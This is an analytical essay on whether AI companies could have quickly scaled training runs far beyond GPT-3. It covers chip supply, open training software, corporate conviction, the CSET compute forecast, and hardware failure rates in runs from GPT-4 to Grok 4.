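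EleutherAI, which was founded to replicate GPT-3, is the clearest case of a group held back by a lack of chips. Google lent it TPUs, but not enough. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then gave it free use of GPUs in return for help testing them, but CoreWeave's budget and the chip shortage limited how many it could offer. EleutherAI finished a model with 20 billion parameters in January 2022, using less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs. He later put the chance that the group had the necessary skills at 40 to 50%. Cottier suspected that this was too high, because the group never had to face the problems of a full-sized run.

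Organisations with experienced staff but no existing machine may have been in an easier position. Former OpenAI staff, including people who had built GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that the company had matched GPT-3 internally within about six months. If the guess is right, experienced people could repeat the work quickly in a new organisation, and the survey missed at least one early model because Anthropic had not published it.

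### Free training software

Few machine-learning researchers had written the code that spreads a model over many chips. A researcher who trained large models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that the main bottleneck for universities was hiring engineers to write this code, since the work is far from what doctoral students normally do or get credit for.

Nvidia and Microsoft released much of this code for free. Nvidia published the first version of Megatron-LM in September 2019 and a much improved one by April 2021, while Microsoft's DeepSpeed included the ZeRO methods. A team using these tools could set the number of chips per layer and the number of pipeline stages. Engineers no longer had to invent the system themselves, though they still had to understand it well enough to repair it.

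The teams behind OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM relied heavily on Megatron-LM, and all but Meta's apparently used DeepSpeed too. Black found both tools frustrating and slow to extend, but he was glad to have them and called Megatron-LM "really fast". A graduate student who had replicated the much smaller GPT-2 thought that a high school student could train a model of that kind with Megatron's code and enough money. Cottier makes a similar claim about GPT-3 and the later version of the software. That seems too optimistic, because faults stopped Meta's and BigScience's engineers even though they had the code.

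Cottier tried to estimate how much time a lack of open software had cost:

| Project | What was missing or available | Effect on the project | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | No suitable open training code | Two months' delay | One to six months |
| OPT-175B | No suitable open training code | Two weeks' delay | One to six weeks |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | No large open dataset or code to prepare one | Four weeks' delay | One to ten weeks |
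| GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3's published settings | One month saved | Zero to three months |

These estimates are informed guesses, but all are small compared with Jones's eighteen months. They also concern models no larger than GPT-3. A company planning the hundredfold run could not download a system already shown to work at that size.

The dates in the survey can't show how much the software mattered. Of the ten models in the table, only Gopher finished before April 2021, and DeepMind used its own tools. The other nine came after Nvidia improved its software, but also after the A100 was released and after OpenAI had shown that a model of this size was worth having. Any of the three might explain why so many organisations succeeded in the following year.

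### What DeepMind and Google lacked

Cottier thinks that before GPT-3, the richest companies, such as DeepMind and Google, already had enough engineers, data and computing power, but had not realised how useful such models would be or how predictably larger ones would improve.

DeepMind trained Gopher in 920 hours, or 38 days, using nearly twice GPT-3's compute. Since DeepMind could do this by December 2020, it was unlikely to have lacked an essential skill that May, when GPT-3 was published. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked with language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to train such a model even before OpenAI did, though she wasn't sure it would have been a priority.

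Google finished PaLM about eleven months after DeepMind finished Gopher, although both laboratories had the same parent company and used TPUs. Cottier attributes the gap to different levels of interest in scaling, ranking OpenAI first, DeepMind second and Google last. That is plausible, but PaLM used more than four times Gopher's compute and ran on newer chips, so some of the extra months may have gone on preparing a harder run. Google had also trained a 137-billion-parameter model before September 2021, though it was probably weaker than GPT-3.

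If a lack of belief was the main thing holding rivals back, news of GPT-3's success should have sped them up. Cottier estimates that the news brought DeepMind's and Google's work forward by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He based this partly on how surprising GPT-3 was. Trends in training compute and one researcher's opinion suggested that it had arrived about 11 months early, but he lowered the estimate because interest in language models was already growing.

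There is little evidence about DeepMind's and Google's motives. Cottier writes that he had "almost no knowledge" of what they had planned around the time of GPT-3, that many of his main conclusions rest on logical arguments and intuition more than on hard evidence, and that he often generalised from a few cases. His finding that these companies were able to match GPT-3 is fairly safe because they did so, but his explanation of why they had not done it earlier depends on a few remarks from people who had worked there.

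### Branwen and Jones on conviction

Gwern Branwen had given much the same explanation in a long comment on Jones's post, within days of its publication. Branwen argued that Google's researchers were too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea, and that DeepMind thought general intelligence would require building something like the brain, module by module. In Branwen's account, OpenAI was betting on scale because it had less money than DeepMind and could not beat DeepMind at the modular approach. Competitors had the budgets to copy OpenAI but lacked "the courage of their convictions", which Branwen thought no amount of money or GPUs could provide.

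DeepMind held back for less time than Branwen expected. It finished Gopher five months later, but outsiders did not learn this until it published the paper in December 2021. In mid-2021, Branwen still maintained that nobody at the relevant companies really believed in scaling. Such secrecy makes outsiders' accounts of what a company believes unreliable, because for a year an observer could mistake an unpublished project for a lack of interest.

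In the original comment, Branwen thought that rivals could copy OpenAI's work "relatively easily", but warned in brackets that nobody should underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" involved. So even the strongest advocate of the conviction theory allowed for some practical difficulty at the scale OpenAI had already reached.

By GPT-3's second anniversary, several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, and DeepMind and Google were now making scaling a priority, according to Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). Branwen still called belief in scaling a minority view among researchers, many of whom were hostile to it. He also described a GPU shortage so persistent that many people never got an A100 and were still using five-year-old V100s, so more conviction about scaling would not have helped them. He predicted that $10 million runs would become increasingly ordinary.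 That sum is a fiftieth of the $500 million in Jones's argument.

Nine months after his post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He thought his main mistake was assuming that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people he would have expected to.

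He now considered a hundredfold increase within eighteen months very unlikely, but thought there was a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger. Google came close to this with PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute. It finished PaLM some 16 months after his post and revealed it five months later.

Jones still held to the overhang claim. He thought companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but that persuading them to do so was much harder than he had expected. He was "not unhappy about this". However, he had learned little new about the engineering. Nobody had announced a giant model, but that would also have been true if companies had looked into the idea and found it impractical.

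### From matching GPT-3 to a run a hundred times larger

Several companies already had a machine big enough to match GPT-3, and the survey shows that DeepMind and Google could have built GPT-3 earlier. But no company is known to have had a machine big enough for a run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute. The chips that trained Gopher in 38 days would have needed almost six years for such a run. PaLM, the largest run in the survey, used less than a tenth of the compute that a hundredfold run would have needed.

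Unwillingness and inability are also hard to separate at that scale, because a company's doubts about returns may include doubts about engineering. Suppose that a run costs *C* and that a successful model would be worth *V*. If *p* is the chance that the engineers can complete the run and *q* is the chance that the finished model is as useful as hoped, the company should pay only if

*pqV* > *C*.

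Suppose a training run would cost a company $1 billion, the model would be worth $4 billion, and *q* is 0.5. If the engineers are 90% likely to succeed, the expected value is $1.8 billion and the run is worth funding. If they are 40% likely to succeed, the expected value is $0.8 billion and the company should refuse. The executives have the same opinion of scaling in both cases, but an outsider who saw only the refusal might conclude that they lacked conviction.

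This problem largely disappears for runs of GPT-3's size after May 2020, because OpenAI had shown that engineers could complete one. Google's slowness to follow is therefore fair evidence of low interest. But for a run a hundred times larger, nobody outside the companies knew what their engineers expected. Turc's reaction to GPT-3 is suggestive. She thought its results were not surprising to researchers at the cutting edge, but that it was "impressive from an engineering point of view".

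Some people doubted the returns for reasons unrelated to engineering. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that enthusiasts relied almost entirely on one observation, that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Even if a large enough model would be intelligent, investors needed to know roughly how large. Someone who accepted this argument could refuse to fund a giant run while expecting no engineering problems.

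People who trained large models seem to have expected a delay but no permanent limit. About nineteen months after Jones's post, another commenter reported that acquaintances who did this work were very confident of seeing models with 100 trillion parameters, almost 600 times the size of GPT-3, before 2030, but did not expect them within two years. This account is second-hand, and the commenter didn't explain whether the acquaintances were waiting for money, chips or software.

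Even a company that believed in scaling and trusted its engineers could also have had a good reason to wait, because training was getting cheaper. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much, mainly because the chips were better. He also calculated that a team following the Chinchilla work of 2022 could match GPT-3's predicted loss with a third of the compute. Together, these improvements would cut the cost to about a twentieth in two years. Nobody could have counted on the second one in 2020, but a company that expected cheaper chips and did not fear its rivals had little reason to hurry.

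How an overhang develops depends on why companies delay larger training runs. Branwen pointed out in 2022 that if reluctance or a weak economy held back spending while hardware kept improving, companies could catch up later, and the delay would itself create an overhang. If companies are instead waiting for engineers to learn how to run larger machines, they cannot use all the extra chips in one run until the engineers have learned.

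## Larger runs after 2022 as a test of the obstacles

In January 2022, when Jones's eighteen months ended, Lohn and Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the strongest case that such obstacles would soon limit training runs. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that the largest runs could not keep growing as fast as they had in the previous decade. Companies have since trained models with more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute, so Lohn and Musser's reasons can now be tested against those runs.

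### The CSET forecast

In 2018, OpenAI's researchers found that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser thought this pace would end within a few years at most, and perhaps already had, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and splitting a very large model over many processors created communication bottlenecks. They thought progress would come to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, though they did not expect compute to stop growing.

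If compute had kept growing at the old rate from GPT-3's actual size, the largest run would have reached a hundred times GPT-3's compute in April 2022. That is only three months after Jones's outer limit, so his timetable was not much faster than the existing trend.

To estimate costs, Lohn and Musser used Google's price for its TPU v3 chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at peak speed. The trend implied a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, costing more than $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost of a run would pass that of finding the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only eleven months later.

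Lohn and Musser's estimate of chip supply was much weaker. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that 37% of its graphics chips went there, and arrived at roughly 35 million accelerators a year from all manufacturers. Nvidia's share would be 28 million, but its data-centre sales in the year to January 2022 were $10.6 billion. That is about $380 per chip, and an A100 cost at least $10,000. Lohn and Musser knew their figure was probably too high. Correcting it strengthens their case against the trend, because they had calculated that by the end of 2025, even with 35 million chips a year, a single model would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years.

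Only their third reason could have meant a limit on model size. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG already occupied 280 GPUs on 35 servers. Lohn and Musser called managing the traffic between chips "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that anyone could split models like GPT-3 over many more chips than engineers were already using.

Yet their figures for a hundredfold run were modest. They defined GPT-4, which did not exist yet, as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. That would require 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would require 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. The GPU counts assume the best speed from Nvidia's tests, 163 trillion FLOP per second on each A100. Finishing the smaller run in three months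 would take about 31,000 GPUs, close to the counts calculated from OPT-175B's speed.

So two of the three reasons, cost and chip supply, were weak evidence against Jones. A hundredfold run would have cost less than half of his $500 million and needed a small share of the chips Nvidia sold in 2021. Of the three, only network congestion could have prevented it.

### Why the old growth rate ended

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of the largest runs grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a fivefold annual increase for leading language models since 2020. Had the old trend continued, the largest run would have used about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released that month, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than 1/400 of that.

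They were wrong about what would replace the trend. Fivefold growth is still very fast, and it has multiplied the compute of leading language models by about 10,000 since 2020. Companies also found better algorithms but did not substitute them for larger runs.

Cost is enough to explain the slowdown. Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year while compute has risen fivefold, so the cost per operation fell by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If compute had kept growing at its earlier rate, costs would have risen eightfold a year. Starting from GPT-3's $5 million in 2020, a single run would have cost about $170 billion by 2025. Chip supply could not have kept up either. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since.

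A run of fixed size, by contrast, became much cheaper. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the hundredfold run for which Jones had budgeted $500 million four years earlier.

The slowdown can be explained without congestion, but it did make congestion easier to manage. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading machines grew only 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about five years. The rest of the growth in compute came mainly from faster chips and longer runs, with the ten largest runs lasting 1.4 times longer each year. In 2020, a run on V100s with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would have needed almost seventy times as many chips as a two-month GPT-3 run, a larger single increase than any later team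 has had to make.

### GPT-4's size and performance

OpenAI's GPT-4, announced in March 2023, was the first model trained with anywhere near a hundred times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (67 times GPT-3's compute) from the likely hardware and length of the run, but rates the estimate as low-precision.

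OpenAI spent six months adjusting GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it, so the main run must have ended by about September 2022. Lee (2025) reports in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the run took 90 to 100 days. If OpenAI used A100s and got the same useful speed from each as Meta did during OPT-175B's best periods, it needed about 23,000 of them on 2,900 hosts. That is over twenty times as many hosts as Meta had struggled with the previous winter.

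GPT-4 also bears on Jones's premise that performance would keep improving with scale. OpenAI's early work on scaling had suggested that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-4 took about 243,000. Shortly after the run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*,

where *C* is the training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate. The larger model was also much more capable. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, whereas its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

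The smooth curve was partly an engineering achievement. OpenAI writes that it is not feasible to tune each model extensively in very large runs, so it built software and training methods that behave the same way at every size. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute uses about 1/150 of GPT-3's, which would cost roughly $33,000 at the price Jones assumed, so a team can afford many trials. Meta's engineers had no comparable methods in 2021, when their small experiments failed to predict what the large model would do. A loss curve cannot predict broken hosts or bugs, but it can help engineers notice when something has gone wrong.

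### How much of the wait was engineering

In its GPT-4 announcement, OpenAI said that over the previous two years it had rebuilt all of its training software and, with Microsoft's cloud division, had designed a supercomputer "from the ground up" for its own work. About a year before the announcement, it trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system, and found and fixed some bugs. The GPT-4 run was then more stable than any of OpenAI's earlier large runs.

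Taken literally, these dates divide the 28 months from GPT-3's publication to the end of the GPT-4 run into three parts:

| Period | Length | What OpenAI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to March 2021 | 10 months | No rebuilding mentioned |
| March 2021 to June 2022 | 15 months | Rebuilding software, designing the machine, test run |
| June to September 2022 | 3 months | Training GPT-4 |

Engineering therefore accounts for at most about 15 months of the wait before training began, though "two years" is a round figure that could be off by several months. Some of those 15 months would have passed even with perfect software, because the machine still had to be built. Meta needed a year and a half to build a cluster of 16,000 A100s. The software work and the construction overlapped, so OpenAI's statement cannot show which of them delayed the run.

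When Microsoft agreed in 2019 to build OpenAI's first supercomputer, it was not entirely sure it could build something that big in its cloud without it breaking, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. Lockwood notes in *Microsoft supercomputers* that very little is public about the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2022.

OpenAI was, by its later account, about ten months into rebuilding its software for larger runs when outsiders misread the wait for GPT-4. Lohn and Musser suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to profitable products such as Codex, its programming model.

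A company that started the same preparation on the day Jones published his post, and worked at the same pace, would have finished training in January 2022, exactly at his limit. But OpenAI was the most experienced team in the world at training large models, and its run was slightly smaller. A less experienced company would probably have taken longer.

### Llama 3 and failures per host

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is better documented. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's, based on the published parameter and token counts rather than guesses about the hardware. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had probably passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in late 2023, but that estimate is much less certain.

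Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of the Llama run, which used 16,384 H100 GPUs. At eight GPUs per host, the run used 2,048 hosts for about 110,600 host-days, so it had 3.8 failures per thousand host-days, compared with about 14 for OPT-175B. In under three years, the number of hosts in Meta's runs had grown more than sixteenfold, while failures per day had grown only about fourfold.

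| Source of the failure rate | Failures per thousand host-days | Time between failures on 2,048 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | About 14 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's larger A100 cluster | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Meta's smaller A100 cluster | 2.34 | 5.0 hours |

The comparison with OPT-175B is inexact because the OPT-175B figure comes from host replacements. But the Llama rate lies between the rates of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

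Their study of the A100 clusters also describes how Meta automated much of what the OPT-175B team had done by hand. Software checks every host every five minutes for faults such as broken network links, memory errors and GPUs that have stopped responding. After a serious fault, the software removes the host to keep it from breaking a second job, and restarts the interrupted job on other hosts without waiting for an engineer.

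Keeping the clusters reliable took continual work. A driver bug caused most failures on the larger cluster in late 2023, file-system faults became prominent the following spring, and bad network links on a few hosts raised the failure rate that summer. New checks often made the failure rate appear to rise because they detected faults that nobody had noticed. Automatic restarts could also disrupt other jobs. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 interruptions to other jobs as it reclaimed its GPUs.

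### GPT-4.5 and training across several clusters

OpenAI met new problems when it went beyond GPT-4. It did not have enough computing power in any one cluster to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. The team had to train across several clusters, which meant changing how its software tracked the state of the run.

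Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a podcast in which the team discussed the run, reports that failures increased in both number and variety. The engineers also had to choose between delaying the launch to solve known problems and starting anyway. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

Weights & Biases recounts that engineers spent a long time tracking down a rare bug in the fallback version of a basic function that adds up a list of numbers. The bug was especially hard to find because it produced wrong results without stopping the chips, like the tensor parallelism bug that spoiled some of Meta's early tuning runs. According to the same account, OpenAI could by then retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. Much of the original difficulty must therefore have been ignorance, which one successful project can largely remove for the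 next.

It is unclear how big a step GPT-4.5 was. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million in one place, and slightly below the $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 in another. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same price per operation, GPT-4.5 would have taken at least 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 600 times GPT-3's compute. The higher compute estimate fits OpenAI's account better, since a run only three times the size of GPT-4 would probably have fit on one of OpenAI's existing clusters.

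OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, was smaller than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that it used less compute because OpenAI had found a better use for compute, so the difficulty of the larger run was apparently not the reason. With new methods of post-training, the further training that follows the main run, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main run. OpenAI could have combined these methods with a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and its rivals were catching up. Someone who looked only at the size of the runs might have wrongly concluded that they had reached a limit.

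### Clusters of 100,000 chips and more

xAI's Grok-3 took about 1,500 times GPT-3's compute. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need more than four months for it, so xAI probably used at least that many.

At this size, failures come so often that the time it takes to restart matters more than almost anything else. Kokolis and colleagues projected that a job on 131,072 GPUs would run for only 14 minutes between failures at the rate of Meta's larger A100 cluster. The lower Llama rate gives about 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The table applies their approximation for the share of useful time, assuming that the Llama rate holds, that saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and that the team chooses the best interval between checkpoints:

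| GPUs in one job | Time between failures | Useful time with 20-minute restarts | With 5-minute restarts | With 1-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 85% | 93% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 27% | 74% | 87% |
| 200,000 | 15 minutes | None | 56% | 80% |

The approximation becomes unreliable when a restart takes nearly as long as the time between failures, so the lowest figures are only rough. Still, a team whose restarts took 20 minutes could have managed the Llama run with little trouble but would have made no progress on 200,000 GPUs. With one-minute restarts, it would lose about a fifth of its time at that scale. A team could also let the healthy copies of the model continue while it repairs the broken one, instead of stopping the whole job.

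The largest machines are now much bigger. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have one more than twice as powerful by January 2028. These figures are for whole sites, and no company has said it uses all the chips at such a site for a single training run.

The largest known run has grown less. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the record holder.

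| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵, perhaps over 2 × 10²⁶ | 200, perhaps over 600 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

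Larger runs have very probably taken place since, but companies now seldom publish enough to estimate their compute. If Colossus 2 could devote all its chips to one job at 40% utilisation, it would repeat Grok 4's run in ten days and the hundredfold run in about 15 hours. In September 2025, Epoch AI said that machines were growing faster than training runs, so runs could grow very quickly again. Jones said something similar about 2020, but this time the companies have already bought the chips.

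### What success after 2022 shows about 2020

These runs rule out a ceiling at a hundred times GPT-3's compute, or even at more than a thousand times. The experts who doubted that anyone could split a transformer across many more chips were wrong. But the later teams had hardware and knowledge that nobody had in 2020, so their success does not show that a company could have done the same then.

An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a V100, so Meta needed only 2,048 hosts for Llama 3.1 405B. In 2020, a team using V100s would have needed 20,000 hosts to finish a hundredfold run in three months. Meta's success shows that engineers could run about a tenth of that number. The runs on 100,000 GPUs were closer, at about 12,500 hosts, but they took place nearly five years after Jones's post, when teams had much better software for recovering from failures.

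GPT-4 is the most informative case because OpenAI probably trained it on A100s, which went on sale in 2020, and nothing known about the run required a later invention. But OpenAI's knowledge of how to do the run in 2022 came partly from runs that had not yet happened in 2020. After GPT-3, it rebuilt its software and tested the result on GPT-3.5. By then it could also read about how DeepMind had trained Gopher and what ratio of text to parameters worked best.

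Unlike a physical limit, a shortage of knowledge is an obstacle that a company can pay people to work on, but they still need time to find the answer. Many faults appeared only in large models or after weeks of training, and Meta based its health checks on failures that had already happened. With unlimited funds, a company could have run more trials in parallel in 2020, but it would still have had to wait for each one to run long enough for faults to appear.

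No publicly known later run has tested the 17.5-trillion-parameter version of the hundredfold model either. Llama 3.1 405B has about a fortieth as many parameters, because Meta used most of the extra compute to train on more text.
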